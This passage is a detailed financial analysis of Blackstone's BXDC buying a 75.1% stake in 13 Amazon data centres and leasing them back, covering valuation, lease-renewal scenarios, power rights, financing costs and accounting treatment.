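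Issuing shares at November's prices to buy more property would reduce earnings per share for existing shareholders. If BXDC issued $100 of new shares at $16.73 and bought property yielding 7.0%, borrowing 40% of the price at 5.5%, the new money would earn about $7 a year after the 1% base fee. Raising $100 would take about six shares, and on the same assumptions the existing shares would each earn about $1.42 from the Amazon buildings. The new money would therefore have to earn about $8.50 to keep earnings per share from falling. At $20 a share, BXDC would need to issue only five shares, and earnings per share would stay roughly the same.

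## The price, and what the buildings may be worth when the first lease ends

BXDC is paying $5.0 billion for 647 MW of IT capacity, or about $7.7 million per MW. The estimated first-year rent of $350 million comes to about $541,000 per MW, or $45 per kilowatt (kW) a month. Landlords usually quote data-centre rents per kW because tenants care more about how much equipment a building can power than about its floor area.

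金融界 puts the price in the lower to middle part of a range of $7 million to $12 million per MW for recent large North American deals, but gives no source for the range. It also gives a figure of $5.8 million per MW, which is too low because it divides the price of 75.1% of the buildings by the capacity of all of them. Dividing the $3.755 billion price by BXDC's share of the capacity, about 486 MW, again gives $7.7 million per MW.

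### Why buildings in Virginia cost more than three times as much

Digital Realty, a large listed data-centre landlord, bought stakes in three data centres in Northern Virginia from Blackstone funds in June 2026. The deal valued the buildings at $7.8 billion for 288 MW, or about $27 million per MW, according to the companies' announcement (Blackstone (2026)). That value includes the remaining construction cost, so it is comparable to the price of finished buildings.

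| | Amazon's 13 buildings | Three buildings in Northern Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| IT capacity | 647 MW | 288 MW |
| Value of the whole portfolio | $5.0 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Price per MW | $7.7 million | $27.1 million |
| Capitalisation rate | 7.0% | Over 6.5%, once the buildings are finished and earning full rent |
| Implied net operating income per kW a month | $45 | At least $147 |
| Lease length | 12 years on average | 15 years |
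| Yearly rent increase | 2.75% | 3.6% |
| Tenants | Amazon | Three hyperscalers |

Almost all of the difference in price arises because each kW in Virginia earns more than three times as much income. The lower capitalisation rate there accounts for only about $0.6 million of the $19.4 million gap per MW, because at a rate of 6.5% the Amazon buildings would still be worth only about $8.3 million per MW.

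Part of that extra income pays for equipment. The Virginia price is far too high for powered shells, so those buildings almost certainly come with cooling and electrical equipment. As a rule of thumb, this equipment costs $7 million to $10 million per MW in a large data centre. At that cost, it would account for between a third and a half of the gap.

The other $9 million to $12 million per MW reflects location, the developer's profit and when the tenants agreed their rents. These are hard to separate, but location probably matters a lot. Northern Virginia is the world's largest data-centre market, and less than 1% of its space was vacant at the end of 2025, according to BXDC's registration filing as reported by CoStar News.

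The split also depends on what Amazon is selling. A bare shell with land and a power connection usually costs a few million dollars per MW, so $7.7 million looks high. There are two possible explanations, both inferences. The sale may include some of the cooling equipment, as 金融界 reports, in which case the fit-out accounts for less of the gap with Virginia and location for more. Or Amazon and BXDC may have set the price partly by how much cash Amazon wanted to raise. Some of the rent would then resemble loan repayments, which a new tenant would have no reason to pay, so BXDC might have to accept a lower rent if it ever had to let the buildings again.

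The Virginia buildings suited BXDC's stated strategy better than Amazon's do, since they are in one of its target markets and have several tenants. However, they were worth $2.6 billion each on average, well above BXDC's maximum of $1.5 billion. They were also unfinished, and Digital Realty expected two to reach full income in the first half of 2027 and the third a year later.

### Whether 7.0% is a good yield

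Pell told investors in August that buyers had recently bought close to $30 billion of comparable property at capitalisation rates in the low to mid-6% range (Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust). At rates of 6.0% to 6.5%, the Amazon rent would imply a price of $5.4 billion to $5.8 billion. BXDC is paying 7% to 14% less than that.

The tenant's credit does not explain the discount, because Amazon is rated AA, one step above the AA- average for tenants of the Virginia buildings. A lack of competing buyers does not seem to explain it either, since the investment firm Blue Owl bought a building in Virginia that Amazon rents in the same month.

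BXDC's slower rent growth explains some of the gap in starting yields. A buyer of the Virginia buildings who starts with a yield of 6.5% and gets rent rises of 3.6% a year would catch up with BXDC in year 10, when both would earn about 8.9% of their purchase price. After that, the Virginia buildings would earn more. They also have three more years of guaranteed rent.

The remaining explanation is that investors expect the Amazon buildings to be harder to sell or let when the leases end. 金融界 takes the 7% to mean that institutions will pay for AI-era power assets but will not pay extra on the assumption that the boom will last forever. That fits the numbers, although Amazon may also have accepted a lower price to sell 13 buildings at once.

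### Amazon's three choices in year 12

If the sale closes by the end of 2026, a 12-year lease will end in late 2038. Amazon will probably decide whether to renew before then, because tenants usually have to give notice of a renewal a year or more in advance. The mortgages could force an even earlier decision. If they last ten years, the joint ventures will need to replace them in 2036, with only two years of guaranteed rent left, and new lenders will want to know whether Amazon is staying.

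**If Amazon renews and the rent keeps rising by 2.75%**, the joint ventures would collect about $485 million in year 13, or $62 per kW a month. The buildings' value would then depend on the capitalisation rate that buyers wanted for 12-year-old data centres with ten years of rent ahead. At 7.0% they would be worth $6.9 billion, and at 8.0% about $6.1 billion. The value would fall back to $5.0 billion only if the rate reached 9.7%.

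A lease signed in May 2026 suggests that hyperscale landlords do sometimes fix renewal rents in advance. Hut 8, a cryptocurrency miner that now develops data centres, agreed to let a Texas site for at least $9.8 billion over 15 years, or $25.1 billion if the tenant uses three five-year extensions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). The extensions are worth $15.3 billion, 56% more than the first 15 years, which is what a rent rising by 3% a year would produce if the increases continued through the extensions. Hut 8 could not have put a firm figure on the extensions if they reset the rent to a future market level. The Amazon leases may also fix their renewal rents in advance.

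**Amazon renews after bargaining.** Amazon could let its renewal options lapse, or threaten to, and ask for a lower rent. The lowest rent BXDC should accept depends on what the buildings would be worth without Amazon. Suppose finding a new tenant took two years, the tenant paid $350 million a year, and buyers wanted a yield of 8%. Once let, the buildings would be worth $4.4 billion, or about $3.75 billion in year 12 at a discount rate of 8%. Repairs and letting costs of $300 million, plus $50 million a year for tax, insurance and upkeep while the buildings were empty, would reduce that to $3.35 billion.

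At the same 8%, the buildings would also be worth $3.35 billion if Amazon paid rent of $268 million, 45% less than the $485 million in the first scenario. BXDC would be better off accepting any rent above that than losing Amazon. A 17% cut, to $400 million, would do little damage, as the buildings would still be worth $5.0 billion.

金融界 expects AWS to hold most of the bargaining power after year 12, depending on the renewal terms and how specialised the buildings are. The calculation supports this on BXDC's side, but Amazon would also have a lot to lose by leaving. Amazon also owns 24.9% of the joint ventures, so every $100 million cut from the rent would reduce its own income as a landlord by about $25 million.

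**If Amazon left**, the rent would stop, and the joint ventures would have to pay the property tax, insurance and upkeep that Amazon had been paying. With two years of vacancy, the buildings would be worth about two-thirds of their original price on the assumptions above. With four years, they would be worth about $2.7 billion, or just over half. If the new tenant also paid only $300 million a year, they would be worth about $2.3 billion.

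### Reasons for Amazon to stay

The equipment inside the buildings will cost far more than the rent. BXDC's filing describes spending two to three times the construction cost on equipment as common. If Amazon does the same, and if construction cost about as much as the sale price, the equipment for the 13 buildings would cost $10 billion to $15 billion. Spread over five years, that is $2 billion to $3 billion a year, compared with an initial annual rent of $350 million.

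Amazon would therefore be unlikely to leave just to save on rent. Even the 45% cut in the bargaining example would save it only about $217 million a year, and moving servers or leaving them idle for a few months could easily cost more than that. That cost also makes a threat to leave over the rent less believable. Amazon is more likely to leave because it no longer needs the capacity or because the buildings no longer suit its machines.

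The newer Amazon's equipment is when the lease ends, the more reason Amazon will have to stay. If Amazon replaces its servers every five years, a set installed in year 10 will have three years of use left when the 12-year lease ends. If it replaces them every four or six years, a set will wear out in year 12, and Amazon could leave without abandoning working servers. Amazon knows when the leases end, so it can plan its purchases around those dates.

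BXDC cites a historical renewal rate of over 90%, which is encouraging but is an average over many leases. At that rate, a landlord with a hundred tenants might expect to lose fewer than ten. BXDC has one tenant on two campuses, and Amazon could leave several buildings for the same reason it left one.

Blackstone has a closer precedent in Virginia, where it and COPT Defense Properties own powered shells that AWS rents. They refinanced those buildings in 2025, so lenders still accepted them as collateral. The refinancing is only indirect evidence about whether AWS will renew its leases, because the lenders may have been relying on the rent still due under the current leases or on how easy it is to find tenants in Virginia.

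### Finding another tenant

Amazon would be easy to replace as a tenant in the 2026 market. According to Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust, vacancy in US data-centre markets fell to a record low of about 1% in the first quarter. Pell expected tenants to lease more than 20 gigawatts (GW) of US capacity during the year, up from 13 GW in 2025. The Amazon portfolio is about 3% of 20 GW, so at that pace tenants would lease the same amount of capacity in less than two weeks.

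The same boom could make the buildings harder to let in 2038. If most of the 33 GW leased in 2025 and 2026 is on terms of 10 to 15 years, those leases will run out between the mid-2030s and the early 2040s. BXDC could be looking for a tenant at the same time as many other landlords, some with buildings in better places.

On the August earnings call, Ari Klein, an analyst at BMO Capital Markets, asked whether BXDC would go beyond Tier 1 markets to buy from hyperscalers. Pell replied that the trust was focused on spending the money from its flotation within the limits it had laid out. Three months later, the trust chose data centres in Indiana and Mississippi. 金融界 warns that if AI demand disappoints, buyers will value the portfolio at a discount because it has a single tenant and is hard to adapt to other uses.

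Public opposition to new data centres may help BXDC, because owners of existing buildings will face less competition if it continues. Brendan Lynch, an analyst at Barclays, raised the subject on the call, and Pell agreed that the opposition was growing and that developers would be building even more without it.

#### Changes in cooling and power density

The buildings may also not suit the computers of 2038. Older data centres typically supply about 10 kW to each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. Recent AI racks use more than 100 kW and need liquid cooling, and chip companies have announced plans for racks of about 600 kW. A 50 MW building could power 5,000 racks at 10 kW, 500 at 100 kW, or about 83 at 600 kW.

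Denser racks would leave much of the floor empty, but the building could still use all of its power. The main problem would be the cost of conversion, which would require new pipes, heavier electrical equipment and perhaps stronger floors. At $2 million per MW, converting the whole portfolio would cost $1.3 billion, about a quarter of the purchase price. The tenant of a powered shell normally pays for such work, but would probably ask for a lower rent in return.

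#### Weaker demand for AI

金融界 reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has cut its forecast for global spending on AI chips in 2030 from $1.53 trillion to $923 billion, and its forecast for 2028 by 28%. Spending $923 billion on AI chips alone would still be a large increase from 2026. Pell said in August that the five biggest hyperscalers would spend more than $800 billion that year on chips, buildings, power equipment and everything else.

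The forecast also ends eight years before the leases do. In 2038, Amazon could need much more computing power, or it could do the same work with far fewer machines. During the lease, BXDC is protected from weak demand because Amazon owes the rent even if the buildings are empty. A slump would hurt the trust mainly if it came around the time of a renewal or made the mortgages harder to refinance.

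### Who controls the electricity

金融界 argues that the value of the 647 MW rests on scarce access to the grid. It says new high-voltage lines in the United States take ten years on average, and that these shells will always have tenants waiting as long as the shortage lasts. The argument holds only if the shortage lasts until 2038, even though power lines started in 2026 should be finished by then, and if the power stays with the buildings when Amazon leaves.

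The second condition is uncertain, because a building's grid connection and its electricity supply can belong to different parties:

- The substation and the cables to the building may belong to the utility, to Amazon or to the joint ventures.
- The supply contract is between the utility and its customer. It sets how much power the customer may draw and what it must pay.
- On a shared campus, the customer may be able to move power between buildings.

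Neither company has disclosed who holds these rights after the sale. Amazon probably keeps the supply contracts, since it arranged the power for its campuses and will go on using it. Tenants on triple-net leases also usually buy their own electricity. Indiana Michigan Power is the utility for the Indiana campus if that campus is New Carlisle, and Entergy Mississippi is the utility for the Mississippi campus if it is in Madison County.

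When the leases end, Amazon might transfer the power contracts to a new tenant, which would normally need the utility's consent. It might instead cancel them and leave the next tenant to apply for power. The worst outcome for BXDC would be for Amazon to move the power to its other buildings on the same campus. BXDC would then have 13 large, empty buildings with no way to run computers in them. BXDC's presentation puts the wait for a new supply in the top markets at seven years. At the first-year rent, a wait that long would cost BXDC $2.45 billion in lost rent, almost half of what the buildings cost.

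A landlord can prevent this by holding the power supply contract itself, or by requiring in the lease that the tenant hand over its power rights when it leaves. BXDC and its lenders had strong reasons to ask for such a clause. If the leases contain one, the buildings are a much safer investment than one would expect from their locations.

Electricity contracts could also give Amazon a reason to stay. Under rules that Indiana's regulator approved in 2025, Indiana Michigan Power requires new large customers to commit to at least 12 years after an initial build-up period, and to pay for most of the power they reserve even if they don't use it. If those rules apply to these buildings, Amazon could still owe money for electricity after its first lease ends. It is unclear whether the rules apply, because Amazon announced the New Carlisle project before the regulator approved them.

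### What the outcomes mean for BXDC's equity

BXDC is putting in about $1.88 billion, and the joint ventures are borrowing $2.5 billion. The following example assumes that the joint ventures pay 5.5% interest for 12 years without repaying any of the loan during that time, that Amazon pays the rent in full, and that the joint ventures pass on all the remaining cash each year. It leaves out taxes, selling costs, Blackstone's fees and BXDC's overheads.

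| Value of the buildings in year 12 | Left after repaying the loan | BXDC's 75.1% share | BXDC's yearly return over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion (50% of the original price) | $0 | $0 | 3.9% |
| $3.75 billion (75%) | $1.25 billion | $0.94 billion | 7.8% |
| $5.0 billion (100%) | $2.5 billion | $1.88 billion | 10.3% |
| $6.9 billion (138%) | $4.4 billion | $3.3 billion | 13.2% |

If the buildings keep their value, BXDC gets back what it put in, on top of 12 years of income. If they lose half their value, its equity is worth nothing, but its return is still positive because it would have received about $2.4 billion in cash over the 12 years, more than its original investment. At a higher interest rate of 7.0%, that cash would fall to about $2.1 billion and the return to less than 2% a year.

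Not every shareholder would profit from the 3.9% return. As a REIT, BXDC will have paid most of the cash to its shareholders as dividends, so those who bought at the flotation would have recovered their money gradually. Someone who bought in year 11 would have received very little of that cash before the equity became worthless.

BXDC might also have to put in more money even if the value fell by much less than half. If the loan came due in year 12 and new lenders would again lend only half of the buildings' value, the joint ventures could borrow $1.875 billion against buildings worth $3.75 billion. That would leave them $625 million short of repaying the old loan, and BXDC's share of the shortfall would be about $470 million. If the buildings were worth $2.5 billion, the shortfall would be $1.25 billion and BXDC's share about $940 million. The trust could refuse to pay and let the lenders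 take the buildings, provided the loan gives the lenders no claim on the trust's other assets.

On the estimates above, the buildings would lose half their value only if Amazon left and either BXDC took more than four years to replace it or the new tenant paid much less than Amazon does now. Losing the power supply could cause either outcome.

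## Why Amazon would sell buildings it still needs

The sale will cost Amazon less than an ordinary bond only if the buildings lose about half their value by the end of the first lease. Amazon has an AA credit rating, as secwatch.observer notes, and can probably borrow for about ten years at around 5%. Instead, it has agreed to pay rent that starts at 7.0% of the buildings' price and rises every year, and when that lease ends it will own only a quarter of them.

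The AWS executive Dina quotes gave no financial reason for the sale, so the motives below are inferences by journalists, by the buyer or from the numbers.

Renting is normal for Amazon. The note on *Commitments and Contingencies* in its 2025 accounts lists $106.9 billion owed on operating leases at the end of that year, and another $96.4 billion on signed leases that had not yet begun. The rent on the 13 buildings, about $4.9 billion over 12 years, would add only 2.4% to the combined total. It is less clear why Amazon would give up buildings it has already paid for.

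### Amazon's spending, cash flow and borrowing

Amazon's business produces more cash every year, but its spending on property and equipment has grown much faster. The figures below come from Amazon's fourth-quarter results (2026) and third-quarter results (2026). The middle row is the difference between the other two.

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | 12 months to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 115.9 | 139.5 | 168.3 |
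| Spending on property and equipment, less sales and incentives | 77.7 | 128.3 | 210.7 |
| Free cash flow | 38.2 | 11.2 | −42.4 |

Amazon planned in February to spend $200 billion in 2026 and raised the figure to $220 billion in July. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the main reason was the higher price of memory chips (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports from the earnings call that capital expenditure was $75.9 billion in the third quarter alone and that Amazon expects the yearly total to rise significantly in 2027. Jassy told investors on the call that Amazon could fund the plan.

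Much of the money has come from lenders:

- In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon raised $53.4 billion in long-term debt, according to Amazon's first-quarter filing (2026).
- In June it sold C$14 billion of bonds (about US$10 billion), a record for the Canadian corporate bond market, according to Reuters' *Amazon issues record-setting Canadian dollar-denominated corporate bond deal* (2026).
- In July it set out to raise at least $25 billion from an eight-part dollar bond sale, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn*, reported.
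- In September it sold its first sterling bonds, for £4.25 billion, or about $5.8 billion, according to Sunil (2026), in *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale*.
- On 1 December it priced $13 billion of convertible notes, which the holders can exchange for shares, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030* (2026).

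These come to about $107 billion, assuming the July sale raised only its minimum. Amazon's bonds had a market value of about $61 billion at the end of 2025, so it borrowed far more during the next year than it owed bondholders at the start of 2026. It also began 2026 with more than $100 billion in cash and marketable securities.

The data-centre sale should bring in about $4.4 billion, or 2% of Amazon's capital expenditure for 2026. Amazon spends that much in a little over five days at its third-quarter rate of capital spending.

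### What the money costs

Suppose Amazon kept the buildings, borrowed $5.0 billion at 5% and paid the lenders each year what it would have paid in rent. The first payment of $350 million would cover $250 million of interest and repay $100 million of the loan. The payments would grow by 2.75% a year. After 12 years, Amazon would own the buildings and still owe about $2.6 billion. Selling is the better choice only if the buildings are then worth less than the remaining debt.

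The same result follows from the present value of the rent, which is the amount that would cover all 12 payments if Amazon set it aside today and earned interest on it. For a first-year rent *R*, yearly growth *g* and borrowing rate *r*, with rent paid at the end of each year, it is:

*PV* = *R* × [1 − ((1 + *g*) ÷ (1 + *r*))¹²] ÷ (*r* − *g*)

With *R* at $350 million, *g* at 2.75% and *r* at 5%, the present value is $3.56 billion. The buildings' price, *P*, is $5.0 billion, so the other $1.44 billion pays for whatever they are worth after year 12. The break-even value in year 12 is that remainder plus 12 years of interest:

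*V* = (*P* − *PV*) × (1 + *r*)¹² = $1.44 billion × 1.796 = $2.58 billion

The 5% is an illustration, and recent evidence on Amazon's actual borrowing cost is indirect. The convertible notes of December 2026 pay only 0.75% because buyers can exchange them for shares at about $341 each, 30% above the share price on the day the notes were sold. Amazon is spending about $1.4 billion of the proceeds on capped calls, contracts that compensate it for the cost of such exchanges up to a certain share price. If the $1.4 billion is counted as a borrowing cost, Amazon receives about $11.6 billion and repays $13.0 billion plus interest just over three years later. This is equivalent to borrowing at about 4.6% a year, provided the share price stays below the cap.

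A plain 12-year bond would probably cost more than that, because lenders usually want a higher rate for a longer loan. Amazon's ten-year dollar bonds paid about 4.65% in November 2025, before most of its recent borrowing. A 12-year yield of 5% to 5.5% therefore seems a reasonable estimate for late 2026.

| Amazon's borrowing rate | Present value of 12 years' rent ($ billion) | Break-even value in year 12 ($ billion) | Break-even as a share of the price |
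|---|---|---|---|
| 4.65% (ten-year bonds, November 2025) | 3.64 | 2.35 | 47% |
| 5.0% | 3.56 | 2.58 | 52% |
| 5.5% | 3.46 | 2.93 | 59% |
| 6.0% | 3.36 | 3.30 | 66% |

Even at 6%, the buildings would have to lose a third of their value for the sale to beat a bond. Two simplifications in the table make the sale look slightly better than it is. Tenants usually pay rent monthly in advance, which would lower the break-even at 5% from $2.6 billion to about $2.4 billion. Transaction costs of 1% would lower it by about another $0.1 billion. The calculation also ignores taxes.

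Solving the formula for the interest rate gives the rate that Amazon is in effect paying, which depends on what the buildings turn out to be worth. If their value grows at the same 2.75% as the rent, the rate is the starting yield plus the growth, 7.0% + 2.75% = 9.75%. The last column below compares the sale with borrowing at 5%, counting only the 75.1% that Amazon is selling.

| Value of the buildings in year 12 ($ billion) | Amazon's cost per year | Gain or loss to Amazon in today's money ($ billion) |
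|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3% | +1.1 |
| 2.5 | 4.9% | +0.04 |
| 3.35 (Amazon leaves, two years empty) | 6.1% | −0.3 |
| 5.0 | 8.0% | −1.0 |
| 6.9 (value grows with the rent) | 9.75% | −1.8 |

About $0.6 billion of Amazon's cash comes from its share of the joint ventures' mortgages, at whatever interest rate the lenders charge. A rate of 5.5% would lower the overall cost of the money from 9.75% to a little over 9%.

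The mortgages also make BXDC's own contribution look expensive. According to the 8-K filed by Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust, the loans are non-recourse, so the lenders have no claim on the owners' other assets. Amazon could presumably have taken out similar loans itself and raised $2.5 billion without selling anything. Selling to BXDC raises only $1.9 billion more than that, and the cost to Amazon of the extra money is BXDC's return. Assuming a 5.5% mortgage, that return is about 10% a year if the buildings keep their value and 13% if their value grows with the rent.

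### Passing on the risk of falling values

Comparing the cost of a bond directly with the cost of the sale makes the sale look slightly worse than it is, because the comparison ignores the risk that Amazon will stop wanting the buildings. If Amazon borrowed $5.0 billion and no longer wanted them in 2038, it would still owe the lenders and would have to find a buyer. After the sale, it can leave when the lease ends and owe nothing more.

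BXDC charges for taking on that risk. If the rent is discounted at 5%, $1.44 billion of what BXDC and its lenders are paying is for the buildings' value after year 12. They would earn about 11% a year on that $1.44 billion if the buildings were worth $5.0 billion at the end of year 12, and 14% if they were worth $6.9 billion.

Whether that is too much depends on how Amazon discounts the buildings' uncertain value twelve years from now. Discounting it at 5% assumes it is as safe as Amazon's own debt, which makes owning look better. At 10%, closer to what shareholders expect from a risky investment, the break-even value rises from $2.6 billion to $4.5 billion. Selling would then make sense if Amazon expected the buildings to lose more than a tenth of their value.

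That expectation would be reasonable, because the price looks high for powered shells. If equivalent shells cost $4 million per MW to build, replacing all 13 would cost $2.6 billion, almost exactly the break-even at 5%. The buildings would be worth more if they came with cooling equipment or a secure power supply, and Amazon probably knows more about its power contracts than any buyer.

Amazon also knows more than outsiders about whether it will renew the leases. Suppose the buildings will be worth $6.9 billion if it renews, and $2.3 billion if it leaves and BXDC takes four years to find a tenant at a lower rent. At a 5% discount rate, selling pays off on average only if the chance of Amazon leaving is at least about 94%. Outsiders would put the chance much lower, since BXDC cites a historical renewal rate of over 90%. But if Amazon already doubted that it would want these buildings in the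 late 2030s, the sale could cost it little. Amazon's 24.9% stake gives BXDC some protection, since Amazon would share in any loss. The mortgages weaken that protection, because Amazon is taking out half the value of its stake in cash at the start.

If the leases fix the renewal rent in advance, the sale could be considerably better for Amazon than the cost table implies. Amazon would have passed most of the risk of falling rents to the buyer while keeping much of the benefit of rising rents.

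The main objection to risk as a motive is that Amazon hardly needs the protection. If the buildings lost half their value, the loss on the 75.1% it is selling would be about $1.9 billion, or roughly 1% of its latest yearly cash from operations. Protection is somewhat more useful because such a loss would probably come during a slump in demand for computing, when the rest of AWS was also doing badly. But Amazon would still own its chips and its many other data centres, so the sale removes very little of its exposure to a slump.

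### Cash for chips

Rojas describes such deals as shifting the upfront construction cost to an outside investor. Here, Amazon paid for construction itself and is getting its money back afterwards. It could then spend the cash on servers and chips, which bring in cloud revenue directly.

The $4.4 billion from the sale would cover 29% to 44% of the $10 billion to $15 billion that equipment for the 13 buildings might cost. But Amazon would then be paying for short-lived equipment through a long lease. If it spent the money on servers that lasted five years, it would still owe seven years of rent after scrapping them.

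AWS is profitable enough to afford expensive financing. In the third quarter, it earned operating income of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion, a margin of 39%. If new chips earn much more than 10% a year, Amazon gains by raising money at 9.75% to buy them, but it would gain more by issuing a bond at 5%. High returns on chips can therefore explain why Amazon raises money, but they explain why it sells buildings only if it cannot borrow enough. Its borrowing record in 2026 gives little sign of that.

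Money may not be what limits Amazon's expansion. Jassy said in the summer that even with $220 billion of spending, Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet the year's demand, according to D'Innocenzio. In October he told investors that customers were taking up capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it, D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Both remarks are consistent with a company waiting for chips, power and finished buildings, which an extra $4.4 billion would do little to speed up.

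### New lenders and room in the bond market

Between June and December 2026, Amazon borrowed in Canadian dollars, US dollars and sterling, and then sold convertible notes. The Blackstone deal fits this pattern by also raising money from mortgage lenders and people who buy property shares for the dividends. Many of these investors would not buy an Amazon bond, or already own as many as their rules allow. The sum also seems less unusual beside these other sales, since the first sterling bonds raised only about $1.4 billion more than the buildings will.

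Bond investors' demand may have limits. Amazon's sterling bond sale attracted weaker demand than a similar one by Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN)’s Debut Sterling Bond Sale Prices Bigger* (2026), which retells a Reuters report. Amazon still increased the size of the sale. But its spending is due to rise again in 2027, so it has good reason to look for other sources of money before it needs them.

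Amazon might also hope that selling buildings will keep its bond yields down by reducing the number of bonds it has to sell. If the buildings keep their value, the money from BXDC's 75.1% stake costs about three percentage points more than a 5% bond, or some $110 million in the first year. For lower yields alone to justify that extra cost, the sale would have to reduce the interest rate on all $107 billion of Amazon's 2026 borrowing by 0.1 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from avoiding $4.4 billion of bonds, which would have added about 4% to the total.

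The argument would be stronger in a crisis, when companies can find it hard to sell bonds at a reasonable rate. But a listed property trust would probably be short of money then too, because it has to raise cash from shareholders and mortgage lenders. BXDC's shares were already trading below their flotation price while demand for data centres was strong.

### A better-looking free cash flow

Property sales raise Amazon's free cash flow because the company subtracts the proceeds from its spending on property and equipment. Money borrowed through a bond does not count towards free cash flow. If the deal qualifies as a sale under accounting rules and all of the $4.4 billion counts, it would have raised the latest twelve-month figure from −$42.4 billion to about −$38.0 billion. If the deal is treated as a loan, the figure would not change.

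The timing would suit this motive. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading on 29 October, as investors worried about how quickly it was using up cash, according to D'Innocenzio. The Blackstone agreement followed less than two weeks later, and the companies aim to complete it before Amazon's financial year ends. The fall in the share price cannot have prompted the deal, though, because a deal of this size takes months to negotiate.

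The improvement would also happen only once, while the rent would reduce cash from operations every year afterwards. Amazon would need nearly ten such sales to bring the twelve-month figure back to zero, and most professional investors would notice that the money had come from selling buildings.

Jassy does not seem very worried about negative free cash flow either. In Amazon's letter to shareholders, he recalled that capital expenditure also reduced free cash flow during AWS's rapid early growth, and that a senior leader asked in 2014 why the company was in that business at all.

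金融界 puts more weight on the balance sheet. The site interprets moving the buildings off it as a way for Amazon to restructure its finances while it spends heavily on AI. This interpretation also depends on how the accounting rules classify the deal.

### A trial run for larger sales

Amazon may have made this sale mainly to learn how to make others. Negotiating the first lease, joint-venture agreement and rent guarantee takes a long time, and later deals could reuse most of the documents. A finished deal also gives Amazon a market price for its buildings, which it can use in talks with other buyers.

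Pell made a similar point for the buyer in an interview that Rojas quotes, saying the deal "creates a roadmap to do more such deals with hyperscalers or developers". Pell has an interest in persuading shareholders that more purchases will follow. Amazon has not said that it plans to sell more buildings.

To raise $22 billion a year this way, a tenth of its 2026 capital expenditure, Amazon would need five deals of this size annually. With the same proportion of mortgage debt, the buyers would have to put in about $9.4 billion of their own cash each year, nearly five times what BXDC raised in its flotation. Amazon would therefore need several large buyers, such as insurers, pension funds and other property trusts.

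Amazon has plenty of buildings to sell. Based on the ratio of equipment to construction cost in BXDC's filing, buildings would account for a quarter to a third of the cost of a data centre. If that share applied to all $220 billion of Amazon's annual capital expenditure, the company would be spending $55 billion to $73 billion a year on buildings. The true figure is lower because the total also covers robots, satellites and other things unrelated to data centres, but it could still be ten times the value of this deal.

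### Is the sale too small or too expensive to make sense?

A sceptic could argue that the sale is too small to indicate a strategy, and that Amazon's finance team was just trying another way to raise money. The proceeds cover less than a week of capital expenditure, and the first year's rent is about 0.5% of AWS's annualised third-quarter operating income.

The deal is small for Amazon, which had much easier ways to raise $4.4 billion. Two weeks after the announcement, it raised about three times as much from convertible notes. The sale required Amazon to set up two joint ventures, lease back 13 buildings and arrange a set of mortgages. Amazon was therefore more likely testing this kind of deal than simply raising money it needed.

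The more serious criticism is that the deal raises money too expensively. Amazon can borrow at 5%, but if the buildings merely keep their value, it is paying 8% here and giving up about $1.0 billion in today's money. Most of the proposed benefits are worth much less. The improvement in free cash flow is mainly a matter of presentation, and any effect on bond yields is probably small.

The best defence of the 8% is that it lets Amazon leave in 2038 without having to sell 13 ageing buildings, which a bond would not. If Amazon discounts the buildings' future value at 10% and expects them to lose a tenth of their value, the sale costs it nothing extra. A favourable renewal rent would improve the deal further. This defence depends on Amazon being much less optimistic about the buildings than BXDC is, or on lease terms that neither company has published.

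According to Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust, the deal will go ahead only if the joint ventures pay Amazon a specified minimum amount of cash, so the size of the payment clearly matters to Amazon. If either side fails to complete the deal when required, the other can end the agreement and collect $150 million, but nothing more. If Amazon believed the buildings would keep their value, and compared the sale only with a 5% bond, it could come out about $850 million ahead by paying that fee and keeping them. Backing out would damage its reputation with future buyers, which matters more if it hopes to sell to them again. But Amazon knew its borrowing costs when it signed, so it presumably expects the buildings to lose value, or thinks passing on the risk and gaining a new source of money are worth the extra cost.

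## How the deal changes Amazon's accounts

The deal may take the data centres off Amazon's balance sheet, as 金融界 reports, but it would also add a liability for most of the rent Amazon will owe. If the deal counts as a sale, Amazon removes the buildings and records a lease liability of about $3.6 billion, the present value of 12 years' rent discounted at 5%. If it does not, the buildings stay on the balance sheet and Amazon records the cash it receives as a loan.

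Amazon has not disclosed which accounting treatment it will use. It published its latest results on 29 October, 13 days before it signed the agreement, so the sale will probably first appear in its accounts for the end of 2026. Until then, outsiders can only infer the treatment by applying US accounting standards to the reported terms.

Within those standards, ASC 842 covers leases, including sale-leasebacks, and uses the definition of a sale in ASC 606, the revenue standard. ASC 610-20 covers sales of property to buyers who are not ordinary customers. ASC 810 determines which other companies a company must include in its own accounts.

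### Whether the buyer gains control

A sale-leaseback counts as a sale only if the buyer gains control of the property. Deloitte's accounting guide *10.3 Determining Whether the Transfer of an Asset Is a Sale* defines control as the ability to direct the property's use and collect nearly all of its remaining benefits. Accountants look for five signs of control: the seller has a right to payment, and the buyer has legal title, has possession, has accepted the property and bears the main risks and rewards of owning it. A deal can count as a sale without all five. Possession is weak evidence in a sale-leaseback because the seller stays in the building, so Deloitte suggests giving more weight to the risks and rewards.

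The joint ventures seem likely to pass. They will own the buildings, must pay Amazon for them, and will gain or lose from changes in their value. Discounted at 5%, the rent is worth only 71% of the price, so the landlord's return depends heavily on what happens after year 12. Amazon will bear 24.9% of that risk through its stake, and BXDC will bear the rest.

The case for treating the deal as a sale would be weaker if Amazon had given a residual value guarantee, which is a promise to make up the loss if the buildings are worth less than an agreed sum in year 12. According to Deloitte, such a guarantee does not by itself rule out a sale, but a large one can mean that the buyer never took on the risks of ownership. No report of the deal mentions one, and the parent company's guarantee covers only the rent.

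### Rights to buy the buildings back

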